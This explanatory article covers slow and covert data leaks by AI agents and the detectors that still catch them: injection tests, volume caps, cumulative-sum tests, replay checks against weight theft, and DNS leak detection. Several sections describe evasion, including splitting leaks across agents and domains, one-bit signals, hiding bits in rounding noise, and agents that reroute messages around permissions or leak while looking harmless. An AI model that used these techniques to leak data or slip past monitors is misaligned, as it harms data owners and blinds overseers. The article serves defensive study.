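# Slow and hidden data leaks by AI agents, and the signals that still reveal them

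## What counts as a slow or hidden leak by an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. People use agents to write code, answer mail, search the web and move records between company systems. Most of these jobs require access to private data and permission to send information out. A leak happens when private data sent out under that permission reaches someone who should not have it.

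A slow leak, which security engineers call low-and-slow, is spread over many small transfers so that no single transfer, hour or day looks large. A hidden leak travels through what computer scientists call a covert channel, which is something not meant to carry information, such as the choice between two synonyms or the length of the pause between two requests. Leaks are often both slow and hidden because many covert channels carry only a little data at a time, but an agent can also leak readable text slowly or hide a lot of data in one image.

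### The agent loop and the ways out

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's coding agent works, and most agents follow the same pattern. Software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

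Whatever the agent reads stays in the prompt, at least until the software condenses a long history, so a password from the second step may still be available to leak in the two-hundredth. Codex has a sandbox that restricts access to files and the network, but it covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies. Tools from outside providers have to enforce their own limits, and a monitor that watched only the command line would miss their traffic.

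Egress is any data an agent sends out of the system it runs in. Emails, chat posts and uploaded files are the obvious forms. Web requests are less obvious because fetching a page looks like reading. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a site receives, and commonly logs, the full address the agent requests, so any private data in the address reaches the site whatever the agent does with the page. The same happens when software loads an embedded image or prepares a link preview in the background. DNS lookups are even easier to overlook. Before a program can contact a named site, it asks the domain name system for the site's numeric address, and that query can reach a server run by the domain's owner. Text in the name can therefore leave the system even if the program never connects to the site.

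*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds search queries and shell commands to the list. It gives five conditions that must all hold before a compromised agent can leak anything: access to a secret, a trigger, authority to act, an open outbound channel, and someone outside who can receive and decode the result. Monitoring outbound traffic mainly addresses the fourth condition and reveals only part of the fifth.

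*Kairos* (2026), a design for enforcing security rules on agents, places the monitor at the agent's outer boundary. It treats the model, its tools, its memory and any processes it starts as one unit, and forces every outside effect through a small, fixed set of channels for files, network and control. This guarantees coverage only if no other channels exist. *Kairos* also counts the link to the company that hosts the model as internal, and assumes that this company does not collude with an attacker. The assumption is practical, but that link carries the prompt itself and is probably one of the agent's largest outbound streams.

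### Counting bytes and requests

The simplest monitor is a volume baseline, which records how many bytes or requests an agent normally sends and raises an alert when the agent exceeds that by a set margin. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an agent maintaining a company's website averages 40 megabytes and 3,000 requests a day, with standard deviations of 5 megabytes and 400 requests. The operator sets the alert three standard deviations above the average, at 55 megabytes or 4,200 requests. If someone tricks the agent into uploading a 2-gigabyte customer database, the upload triggers the alert. If the agent instead sends 200 extra requests with 100 bytes of private data in each, it leaks 20 kilobytes, enough for several hundred passwords or access keys. That brings an average day's total to only about 40.02 megabytes and 3,200 requests, which doesn't trigger the alert.

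It is also hard to define normal activity for an agent. The same agent may summarise one page today and copy a large code repository tomorrow, so an operator who wants few false alarms will set the alert threshold high enough to allow for the busy days. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C recommends that operators know what normal functioning looks like and log enough to recognise departures from it, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. He adds that attackers usually need several tries, so failed calls can be an early sign of an attack.

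### Two causes that can leave the same record

Prompt injection is text in a page, file or message that an agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve the candidate. This works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, without separating the two internally. Programmers can properly fix SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, by keeping the command and the data apart. David C thinks there may never be an equivalent fix for language models, and advises designers to limit what a misled system can do.

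*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested hidden leaks by an agent with web access, using a small open model, qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, on a local test network. The user always asked the agent to summarise a page. The page's title, description, body or link text contained an instruction to send a secret from the agent's prompt to a collecting server. The agent contacted that server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and in 95% of the successful attacks the answer shown to the user looked harmless. The researchers acknowledge that the set-up favoured the attacker, because the secret was in plain view in the prompt and the standing instructions were minimal. The success rate is therefore a poor guide to current commercial agents. The finding that a leak may not show in the agent's answer should apply more widely, because a reviewer who reads only the answers can't see the agent's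 network requests.

The other cause involves no attacker. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, gave several examples in its reply to NIST's request. In one, an agent without email access discovers that it can relay a message by editing the description of a calendar invite. In another, an agent barred from the personnel system works out salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters. Neither agent exceeds its permissions and nothing malfunctions. Anthropic argues that NIST's guidance on incident response was not designed for such cases. All seven of its example incidents begin with "an attacker", and its advice on detection centres on unauthorised access, stolen credentials and anomalous traffic. The NIST request does recognise the category, and lists prompt injection separately from uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives.

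A leak injected by an attacker and one caused by an agent improvising a shortcut can look the same in an outbound log. The request comes from the same process, with the same valid credentials, through the same tool, perhaps to a service the agent uses every day. A boundary monitor of the kind *Kairos* describes does not register whether a tool call or a script produced the effect. To find the cause, an investigator needs a record of what the agent had read beforehand. The destination may still differ. An attacker has to be able to collect the data, so an injected leak will often go somewhere the agent has never contacted, while an agent improvising a shortcut is at least as likely to use a service already open to it. Checks for unfamiliar destinations therefore probably catch more injected leaks than improvised ones.

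### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the general problem. A customer gives private data to a program, the service, that belongs to someone else, and wants to make sure that the service does not pass the data to its owner. Lampson observed that a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas poor work by the service shows up as wrong results. With an AI agent, the customer is the organisation that deploys it, the service is the agent, and whoever is waiting for the data outside the organisation takes the owner's place.

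Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are files and similar objects that the service can write and its owner can later read. Legitimate channels are outputs the owner is supposed to receive, such as a copy of the customer's bill, whose amount can encode something about the customer's data. Restricting the form of bills cuts this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it is much harder. Covert channels, as Lampson defined them, are things not intended to transfer information at all, such as the load that a program places on a shared machine, which another program can detect. The term "covert channel" is now used more loosely and includes data hidden in the wording of a permitted message, which Lampson would have classed as a legitimate channel.

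The problem persists because Lampson's strictest remedies would make many agents useless. Total isolation works, but a program that can't call any other program can do very little. Under the rule he called masking, the customer determines everything that goes into the permitted and covert channels, for instance by computing the bill herself. Masking suits procurement but not an agent that writes emails, because a user who dictated every word would not need the agent. Lampson's less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity, meaning how many bits can get through.

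Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, a preprint from the company Enclawed, uses the same idea to separate three jobs that a defence may do:

- Destination control decides which hosts an agent may reach, usually with a list of approved ones.
- Content control looks inside the message for recognisable secrets, such as strings in the format of a known access key.
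- Capacity control limits what a message can secretly carry even when its destination is approved and its text looks ordinary.

An agent might post a daily status note to a project tracker that an outside contractor can also read. The tracker is on the approved list and the note contains no key, so the first two controls would allow it. But the agent could still send the contractor one bit a day by choosing between two words for "finished", if the contractor knew the code. Capacity control would rewrite the note in standard wording, or count suspicious content toward a limit for that destination. Metere concedes that no design can reduce the leak to zero, because an agent can always signal one bit by sending a message or staying silent. Destination control can also fail, as OpenAI describes, because an approved site may redirect the request to an unapproved one.

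The harm a low-capacity leak can do depends on what the leaked bits mean. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that limiting how much information leaks need not limit the harm. An ordinary program leaks data without regard to how damaging it is, but a capable agent can pick out the damaging part of a record. A single bit can reveal whether a person has a certain diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it, and it requires the sender and receiver to both know which question the bit answers. Prompt injection seems to make that easy, since the injected text can name the question. Schroeder de Witt grants that capacity limits still protect data when the harm is spread over many bits. A customer database is one example.

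### Errors, delay and entropy

A detector can raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless item, or miss a leak by letting it pass. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests in a day, ten of which carry stolen data, and a detector flags eight of those ten along with 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Its false-alarm rate is only about 1% and its miss rate is 20%, but 100 of its 108 alerts are false. The number of false alarms also depends on the unit being counted. Here, 1% of requests is about 100 false alarms a day, while 1% of the domains contacted might be one or two.

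Published false-alarm rates can depend on knowledge that an operator would not have. Lan and colleagues reported a false-positive rate of zero because none of their 120 control trials on harmless pages contacted the collecting server. They already knew that the server belonged to the attacker. The trials are good evidence that injection caused the leaks, but they do not measure how often a working detector would flag innocent traffic.

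Detection delay is the time between the first leaked byte and the alert. The amount of data lost before the alert is this delay multiplied by the leak rate. At 100 bytes an hour, 7,200 bytes leak before a detector that needs three days to react raises an alert. A 40-character access key would leak in under half an hour, so by the time of the alert the operator could only replace it.

Entropy is Claude Shannon's measure of how unpredictable a string is, in bits per character. If $p_i$ is the share of the string that the $i$-th distinct character makes up, then

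$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The word "banana" has three a's, two n's and one b, which make up 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of its letters. These shares contribute 0.50, 0.53 and 0.43 to its entropy, which totals about 1.46 bits per character. Six identical letters would have an entropy of 0, and six different letters would have 2.58. Some monitors compute entropy for outbound strings because long random keys and encrypted text have higher entropy than ordinary words of the same length.

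The formula depends only on how often each character occurs, so "aaabnn" scores the same as "banana". A string of $n$ characters also cannot score above $\log_2 n$. A four-character piece of a random key therefore scores at most 2 bits, which is also the score of the word "page".

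## How much data can leave under a volume limit?

A volume limit caps how much data an agent may send in a set period. Whether it protects a secret depends mostly on the size of the secret. Take a cap of 4 kB (4,000 bytes) a day for each pairing of one agent with one destination, a figure from research on DNS leaks by Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS*. It would be very strict for web traffic, since the website agent in the earlier example sends 40 megabytes on an average day. If a leak uses the whole cap every day across $n$ pairings, the time it takes is

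$$t = \frac{\text{size of the secret}}{n \times 4{,}000\ \text{bytes a day}}$$

| Secret | Size | One agent, one destination | 50 agents, five destinations each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit keys | 32 bytes each | 125 keys a day | 31,250 keys a day |
| Contract | 20 kB | 5 days | half an hour |
| Customer table | 10 MB | 2,500 days | 10 days |
| Model weights | 1 TB | 685,000 years | 2,740 years |

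No workable volume cap protects the 32-byte key. Even if the operator replaces the key every 90 days, the cap would have to keep the agent from sending 32 bytes in that time, and most web addresses are longer than that.

A thief rarely needs the whole customer table, which would take seven years to leak and contain many outdated records by then. If each record takes up 100 bytes, 40 customers' records can leave every day, and an agent that can judge which records are damaging, as Schroeder de Witt supposes, can send those first. By contrast, the weights of a trained AI model, which are the numbers that make it up, are enormous, and a small part of them is worth little without the rest.

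### The Orange Book's limits

Official guidance on covert channels once set limits by rate alone. The US government's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, or Orange Book, told developers how to judge the security of computers that held classified data. The Department of Defense adopted it as a standard in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*. The Orange Book called a covert channel's bandwidth high if it exceeded 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It called channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, but said systems should be able to audit any channel that could exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds. It allowed slow channels because closing them often slows the system for legitimate users.

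A 256-bit key takes 2.6 seconds to leak at 100 bits per second, 4 minutes and 16 seconds at 1 bit per second, and 43 minutes at 1 bit every 10 seconds. An "acceptable" channel running at 1 bit per second could leak over 300 keys a day. That is 10.8 kB, nearly three times the cap in the table. The guidance works better for bulk data, since the 10 MB customer table would take about two and a half years to leak at that rate.

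### Splitting a leak across agents and destinations

In the last column of the table, the cap applies separately to each pair of agent and destination, so fifty agents that each contact five collecting sites can send 250 allowances of 4 kB, or 1 MB a day. Applying the cap to each agent's total traffic across all destinations cuts that to 200 kB a day, but every additional agent adds another 4 kB. Applying it to the total traffic to each destination cuts it to 20 kB, but an attacker can register more domains. A single 4 kB cap for the whole organisation would defeat both kinds of splitting. It would also stop the organisation's work, because 50 agents like the one in the example legitimately send 2 GB a day.

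Splitting a leak across agents is harder than splitting it across sites, because the attacker must influence many agents at once. A prompt injection on a page that many agents read could do this. Attackers already split stolen files to get around limits on conventional systems. MITRE ATT&CK's *Data Transfer Size Limits*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists the group LuminousMoth, which broke up archives to avoid a 5 MB limit, and the malware Kevin, which sends data in 27-character pieces.

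### Why short time windows forget

A daily cap resets every midnight, so an agent can leak 3.9 kB a day, or about 1.4 MB a year, without ever exceeding a 4 kB cap. Hourly caps usually let more data out. Traffic comes in bursts, so to keep false alarms rare, an operator has to set an hourly cap at a higher multiple of average traffic than a daily one.

A longer window helps because random ups and downs partly cancel over many days while a steady leak adds up. Suppose an agent's daily totals vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a leak adds $L$ to each day. Over $n$ days the leak adds $nL$, but the standard deviation of the total grows only to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The leak therefore reaches three standard deviations above normal after

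$$n = \left(\frac{3\sigma}{L}\right)^2 \text{ days}$$

The choice of what to count can matter far more than the length of the window. If a monitor counts requests, the website agent's leak is 200 a day against a standard deviation of 400. It takes 36 days to stand out, and by then 720 kB has leaked. If the monitor counts bytes, the leak is 20 kB a day against a standard deviation of 5 MB, and the formula gives 562,500 days, or about 1,500 years.

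Even the 36-day figure depends on the agent's normal level staying constant. Agents get new tasks, so operators update their baselines. If they recalculate a baseline from the past month's traffic, it will gradually include the leak, and 3,200 requests a day will count as normal.

### The cumulative-sum test

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a test that removes the need to choose a window. Instead of judging each day separately, it carries unexplained excess forward from one day to the next:

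1. Estimate the normal daily average $\mu$ from a period that is probably free of leaks.
2. Choose an allowance $k$, usually half the size of the smallest daily leak worth catching.
3. Each day, take the day's count $x_t$, subtract $\mu + k$, and add the result to a running total $S$. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold $h$.

As a formula, the third step is

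$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k)$$

Suppose the operator of the website agent wants to catch leaks of 400 requests a day, so $k$ is 200. The normal average is 3,000, so the operator subtracts 3,200 from each day's count. The threshold $h$ is 1,600. In these invented counts, a leak of 400 requests a day begins on day 4.

| Day | Requests | Requests minus 3,200 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
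| 1 | 2,900 | −300 | 0 |
| 2 | 3,350 | +150 | 150 |
| 3 | 2,700 | −500 | 0 |
| 4 | 3,500 | +300 | 300 |
| 5 | 3,100 | −100 | 200 |
| 6 | 3,900 | +700 | 900 |
| 7 | 3,300 | +100 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 3,700 | +500 | 1,500 |
| 9 | 3,200 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 3,600 | +400 | 1,900 (alarm) |

Daily requests never reach the 4,200 that would trigger the simple daily alert, but the running total crosses its own threshold on the seventh day of the leak. At 100 bytes a request, the agent has leaked 280 kB by then.

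Raising $h$ reduces false alarms but delays detection. If daily counts are independent and follow a bell curve, a standard approximation gives an average of about 340 days between false alarms at $h = 1{,}600$, and an average of about 8 days to detect a leak of 400 requests a day. At $h = 2{,}000$, these averages rise to about 940 and 10 days. That seems a good trade-off for one agent, but an operator with 340 agents would still get about one false alarm a day at $h = 1{,}600$. Real agent traffic is also burstier than a bell curve predicts, so a single day of copying a large repository could push the total over the threshold without any leak.

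The test becomes much weaker when the leak is small compared with normal variation. Suppose the agent uses only 20 extra requests a day to leak data, one-twentieth of a standard deviation. The operator can reduce $k$ to 10 and adjust $h$ so that false alarms still come every 340 days on average. By the same approximation, the test then takes about 200 days on average to detect the leak. At 100 bytes a request, 400 kB would have left by then, enough for 12,500 keys. Even when the alarm comes, it is weak evidence of a leak, because false alarms are not much rarer. Lowering the threshold further would shorten the delay but make false alarms more frequent.

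### Upload limits and the theft of model weights

Volume limits are most useful for protecting model weights. In research on weight theft, the thief has usually taken over the inference servers, which run the model. The arithmetic would be the same for an AI agent with equivalent access.

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes the idea in detail in a 2024 post, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. He proposes capping all the data that ever leaves the inference servers. If everything the model writes for its users over its lifetime takes up less space than its weights, the developer can set the cap below the size of the weights and still serve its customers. Even a thief with full control of the servers could then not get a complete uncompressed copy out over the network.

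This depends on how much text the model generates. Greenblatt argues that developers train their best models on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and that a developer expecting to generate vastly more text than it trained on would do better to spend more on training. He therefore expects lifetime output to be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the weights, before any measures to shrink it. In his example, a hypothetical future model with $10^{14}$ bytes of weights writes a 100,000-token book for each of 8 billion people, or $8 \times 10^{14}$ tokens in total. If each token compresses to 0.1 bits, the output is $10^{13}$ bytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

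To reach such low figures, the developer would keep copies of a weaker model, whose theft it could accept, both inside and outside the protected servers. The inside copy predicts what the strong model will write, so only corrections to those predictions have to leave the servers. The post's early experiments on small models got below 1 bit per token, but the results suggested that reaching 0.1 bits would require further measures. At 1 bit per token, the output in the example would be as large as the weights.

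Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, gave the proposal about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to use physical access, and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. The scheme works better for a developer's best model than for a cheap one that generates far more text relative to its size. The post predates today's heavy use of coding agents, which has probably raised output considerably, although an agent's intermediate reasoning doesn't have to leave the servers.

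Compression could also reduce the amount of data a thief has to send. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could compress the weights 16 to 100 times, and that using more accounts to receive the data would shorten the theft further. Even at 100-fold compression, the terabyte in the table would take about 6,850 years to send through one agent to one destination. But an inference service sends out far more than 4 kB a day, so the same compression could shorten a theft through it from months to days.

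Anthropic applied a version of this idea in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers other than states. Its more than 100 security controls included "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the rate at which data leaves the environments that hold the model weights and can block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual. The announcement doesn't give the limit. Anthropic said it expected to reach rates low enough to make stealing the weights undetected very difficult, which implies that it had not reached them yet. It also said that imposing the controls had the benefit of forcing it to work out how data was leaving its internal systems.

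A developer can tighten a cap further by making legitimate output smaller. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) shrank model-written text to about 3% of its original size by having a model rewrite it concisely and then compressing the result. In a more extreme method, a small model sends a large one ten yes-or-no questions and uses the replies to revise its own answer, so only ten bits cross the boundary. This fixed 23% to 72% of the small model's correctable errors on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Part of the gain came from the extra thinking. On algebra problems and a set of competition mathematics problems, the small model did slightly better when it answered the questions itself than when the large model did. The method is therefore far from replacing full answers, but it could save bandwidth on some tasks.

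### Checking model outputs for smuggled weights

Even under a cap on total output, a compromised server can hide pieces of the model's weights in ordinary answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, reduce how much it can hide by replaying answers on a second, trusted server. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a random number generated from a recorded seed picks one. The second server uses the same model, prompt and seed, so it should pick the same token nearly every time. Small rounding differences between runs make the choice uncertain at about 2% of positions. If the compromised server picks different tokens to encode data, its answers will differ from the replay in ways that rounding often can't explain.

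This limits the leak under any encoding. If rounding could plausibly have produced any of $|A_t|$ tokens at position $t$, the server can hide at most $\log_2 |A_t|$ bits there without the verifier rejecting the token. With one acceptable token the server can hide nothing, and with two it can hide one bit. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that less than 0.5% of the original capacity remained. On their figures, stealing a 1 TB model from a service with about a terabyte of daily traffic would take over 200 days instead of about one. The false-alarm rate per token is less clear, since the paper's abstract gives it as below 1% and the introduction as 0.01%.

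The guarantee holds only if the second server is honest, the logs are complete and tamper-proof, and the attacker can neither predict which answers the server will check nor tamper with the random seeds. Every outgoing message must also answer an incoming one, and the attacker must have no other channel, such as the timing of messages. The developer can replay a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. The 200-day estimate assumes that the attacker sends the full terabyte. With 16-fold compression, the theft would take under two weeks. However, the 0.5% is a worst-case bound, and a real attacker would probably fall well short of it.

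Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine weak evidence from many answers. Page's test addresses this problem for daily counts, but it will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a way to combine evidence across answers that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that the prompts and servers remain like those used for calibration.

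The evidence starts at 1, and each answer multiplies it by a factor. Let $A_j$ be 1 if answer $j$ contains a mismatch of a kind that rounding rarely causes, and 0 otherwise. Let $q$ be a cautious estimate of how often harmless answers contain one, and let $\lambda$ be a weight that the monitor sets before it sees the answer. The factor is

$$E_j = 1 + \lambda (A_j - q)$$

With the invented values $q = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 2$, an answer with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 2.8, and one without multiplies it by 0.8. For harmless traffic the average factor is $0.1 \times 2.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1$, so the evidence does not grow on average. If an attack raises the share of answers with a mismatch to 40%, the evidence typically passes the alarm threshold of 200 after about 19 answers. The full method averages seven such products, each for a different kind of mismatch.

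In tests on four open models, the monitor caught every simulated leak by an attacker who could not see the random seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It raised no false alarms on harmless traffic. The researchers also tested the 2025 rule as an alarm that goes off at the first token it classes as dangerous. This alarm flagged at least 98% of harmless streams of 250 answers and missed every leak by attackers without the seed. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the earlier work never proposed using the rule this way, but it shows how badly a per-token alarm can perform without controls for repeated checking.

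An attacker who could see the seed was harder to catch because they could confine the changes to places where rounding errors are common. The monitor caught every such leak from Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token. It caught none within 250 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose harmless answers contain more mismatches, even at 0.030 bits per token. The exact percentages may not carry over to other systems, because the test streams were reshuffled samples from a single set of 250 answers per setting. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that holding leaks to such rates could slow the theft of weights but would not protect small secrets. At 0.030 bits per token, leaking a terabyte of weights would take over 260 trillion tokens, while a 256-bit key would take about 8,500, or roughly 30 answers of the length tested.

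## Can slow leaks through DNS lookups be detected?

Researchers were studying leaks through DNS lookups long before AI agents could make them, and have tested detectors on hundreds of billions of real lookups. The best detectors can catch a leak of a few kilobytes a day without producing more alerts than a security team can handle, but none can reliably catch the theft of a single 32-byte key.

### How a lookup reaches a domain's owner

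To contact login.example.com, a program sends the name to a resolver, a server that finds addresses for an organisation or an internet provider's customers. If the resolver has a recent answer in its cache, it returns that answer without asking another server. Otherwise it asks a root server, which refers it to the servers for names ending in .com, which refer it to the name server for example.com. Whoever registered example.com chooses that last server, which receives the full name. *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol* (Nadler, Aminov and Shabtai, 2017) gives the example of a lookup for passw0rd.example.com, which sends the text "passw0rd" to the domain's owner even if no host has that name.

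An ordinary firewall doesn't prevent leaks through DNS lookups, because the machine with the secret contacts only its own resolver, which passes the name on. Paxson and colleagues point out that even very cautious organisations have to allow lookups, since almost everything people do on the internet starts with one. Organisations that can limit their machines to internal communication are the exception. Blocking individual names is also risky because it may cut off a service that someone needs.

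Criminals have exploited this gap. In 2014, the malware FrameworkPOS stole 56 million card numbers from the American retailer Home Depot over six months by encoding card data in the names it looked up. Spread evenly, that is about three or four cards a second. Another program, Backdoor.Win32.Denis, made a lookup about every 1.5 seconds to communicate with its operators. Nadler and colleagues distinguish such malware from DNS tunnels, which carry general internet traffic inside lookups at much higher rates. People often use tunnels for harmless purposes, such as avoiding the charge for hotel Wi-Fi.

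### Ordinary lookups look strange too

Searching for leaks by flagging long or random-looking names can also flag thousands of harmless lookups. Paxson and colleagues tried this kind of search on a day of 2011 traffic from a US national laboratory, in which 9,400 machines made 35 million lookups. More than 76,000 of the names were at least 100 characters long. Many looked like gibberish, including harmless names from a music service, a backup program and an antivirus product.

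Adding up only the distinct text sent to each domain separates leaks from normal traffic much better than counting bytes or requests. On that day 1,186 domains received at least 4 kB of names, but only 114 received at least 4 kB of distinct names, as most of the others had received the same names many times. The recipient learns little from a repeated name, so a thief sending a document has to keep sending new text.

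Repeated lookups of the same names can still carry some information. A sender and receiver could agree on a code in which the order of a few familiar names spells out a message, and a count of distinct names would miss it. Data can also be carried in the timing of lookups and in the record type, the field for the kind of answer the sender wants.

### Compression as an upper limit

Paxson and colleagues cover all of these with one measurement. For each machine and each registered domain, they take a day's lookups and separate the names, the record types and the times between lookups. They compress each of the three with standard programs such as gzip, keep the smallest result for each, and add the sizes together. The total stays small for a machine that checks the same address all day, because repetition, unlike new text, compresses to almost nothing. If the total exceeds a set limit, an analyst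 investigates the domain.

The limit holds however the sender encodes the data. Compression is reversible, so two different days of lookups can't compress to the same string. There are fewer than $2^n$ bit strings shorter than $n$ bits, so fewer than $2^n$ possible days of lookups compress to under $n$ bits. To avoid an alert, the sender has to pick one of those days, and picking from fewer than $2^n$ possibilities conveys less than $n$ bits. With a limit of 4 kB, $n$ is about 32,000, so a sender who stays under the limit can't send more than 4 kB to that domain from that machine in a day.

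The guarantee has a few small exceptions. The procedure measures the time between lookups only to the nearest 10 milliseconds, assuming that network delays blur anything finer, and it ignores a couple of rarely used fields. In tests with known leaks, the estimated limit was 5% to 11% above the true amount of data.

Compressing everything would take too long on a large network, so a quick calculation first clears the domains that can't be over the limit. If a machine makes $L$ lookups of $D$ distinct names in a domain, and those distinct names contain $C$ bytes in total, the names can convey at most

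$$I_{\text{name}} = C + \frac{L \log_2 D}{8} \text{ bytes}$$

The first term is the text itself. The second is the information in the order of the lookups, since each lookup picks a name from $D$. Suppose a machine makes 2,000 lookups of 16 names totaling 200 bytes. The names could convey at most $200 + 2{,}000 \times 4 / 8 = 1{,}200$ bytes. Similar terms cover timing and record types.

On one day at an industrial research laboratory, the full procedure started with 45 million lookups to 65,000 domains. The resolver's cache had answered 41 million of them, so those never left the site. The quick calculation ruled out nearly all of the domains, and compression ruled out 34 more. Analysts had inspected another 11 on earlier days. One domain remained to be investigated, though on most days there were none.

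Simpler rules did much worse. Paxson and colleagues tried flagging any machine that sent a domain more than 4,096 bytes of names in a day, and got 200 times as many alerts as with the compression estimate. Counting only distinct names gave five times as many. The extra alerts were all false, because the compression estimate had already shown that those lookups could not have carried 4 kB.

### What the searches of real traffic found

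The study covered 230 billion lookups and confirmed 59 tunnels. Of these, 57 came from a feed dominated by one large American internet provider, where the researchers used a looser limit of 10 kB a day. Forty-two of the 57 belonged to a product for evading censorship and 10 to a "free Wi-Fi" service. The researchers couldn't establish the purpose of the other five. Staff at the national laboratory had set up the remaining two tunnels to get free Wi-Fi when travelling. The search also found domains linked to malware, but none of the 59 tunnels was a confirmed theft of data.

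The more relevant results for a company come from three sites whose logs identified individual machines: the industrial laboratory, the national laboratory and a supercomputer centre. With the limit at 4 kB a day, the two laboratories had to investigate one or two new domains in a typical week, and the supercomputer centre about one every seven weeks. The first week was busier, with 16 domains at the industrial laboratory, because the analysts had not yet built a list of known harmless domains.

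Over several years the three sites flagged 833 domains. Two were tunnels and four had links to malware, together less than 1% of the total. The analysts couldn't explain 41, and the rest were harmless services, misconfigured machines or reverse lookups, which find the name that belongs to an address. This low hit rate is tolerable because one or two alerts a week take little time to review, especially since an analyst can often dismiss a well-known domain at a glance.

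Lowering the limit soon makes the work unmanageable. At the industrial laboratory, the number of domains to investigate grew roughly as the limit to the power of −1.38, so reducing the limit from 4,096 bytes to 256 multiplied the number by about 50. If the same relationship held down to the 32 bytes of a key, there would be about 800 times as many domains as at 4,096 bytes, or some 1,600 a week. That figure is extrapolated well beyond the measured range, but it helps explain why nobody runs such a detector with a limit low enough to protect a key.

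### One bit a day, and leaks spread thinly

Paxson and colleagues also argue that some leaks would escape any detector. For example, a program could look up one of two ordinary names in the same domain each day, such as the one for the website or the one for the mail server, with the choice standing for a 0 or a 1. Thousands of harmless machines make the same lookups, so an analyst would need a great deal of other information to suspect this one. One bit may be all that an attacker wants, as implied by Schroeder de Witt's argument about single damaging facts.

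Splitting a leak over several domains, or thinly over many machines, gets around the 4 kB limit and any other cap on what one machine sends to one destination. Paxson and colleagues explicitly leave out such leaks. For several domains, they suggest adding up everything each machine sends to all outside domains, after removing the large harmless ones. For many machines, they note that logs that merge a whole site's traffic would count the pieces together. They tested neither remedy against such a leak, and thought that a leak using many machines and many domains at once might be extremely hard to find.

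An attacker can also imitate a harmless service whose lookups normally contain a lot of data. The detector still flags the domain, but the analyst may wrongly dismiss it. Or the attacker can take over a domain that analysts have already cleared, which nobody checks because it is on the ignore list.

### Watching each domain for six hours

A day is a long time to wait for an alert about a fast leak. Nadler and colleagues shortened the wait by examining each domain once an hour, using the lookups of the previous six hours. Their detector computes six features for each domain:

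- the entropy of the names
- the share of lookups that ask for an ordinary internet address
- the share of names that are unique
- the number of unique names
- the average length of the names
- how much of each name consists of a real English word

An algorithm called an isolation forest then looks for unusual combinations. It repeatedly splits the data at random, and a domain that ends up alone after only a few splits must differ from the others.

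The researchers trained the detector on one day of traffic from Akamai, a company that runs DNS resolvers for large organisations, and tested it on the rest of the week. The traffic averaged 35 million lookups an hour. They added simulated lookups from two malware programs, FrameworkPOS and Denis, and two tunnelling tools. The detector found all four, and flagged both malware programs within an hour. It was set to allow one false alarm per 50,000 domains, and wrongly flagged 18 domains over the six test days. After the first two days, it flagged no more than one new harmless domain a day.

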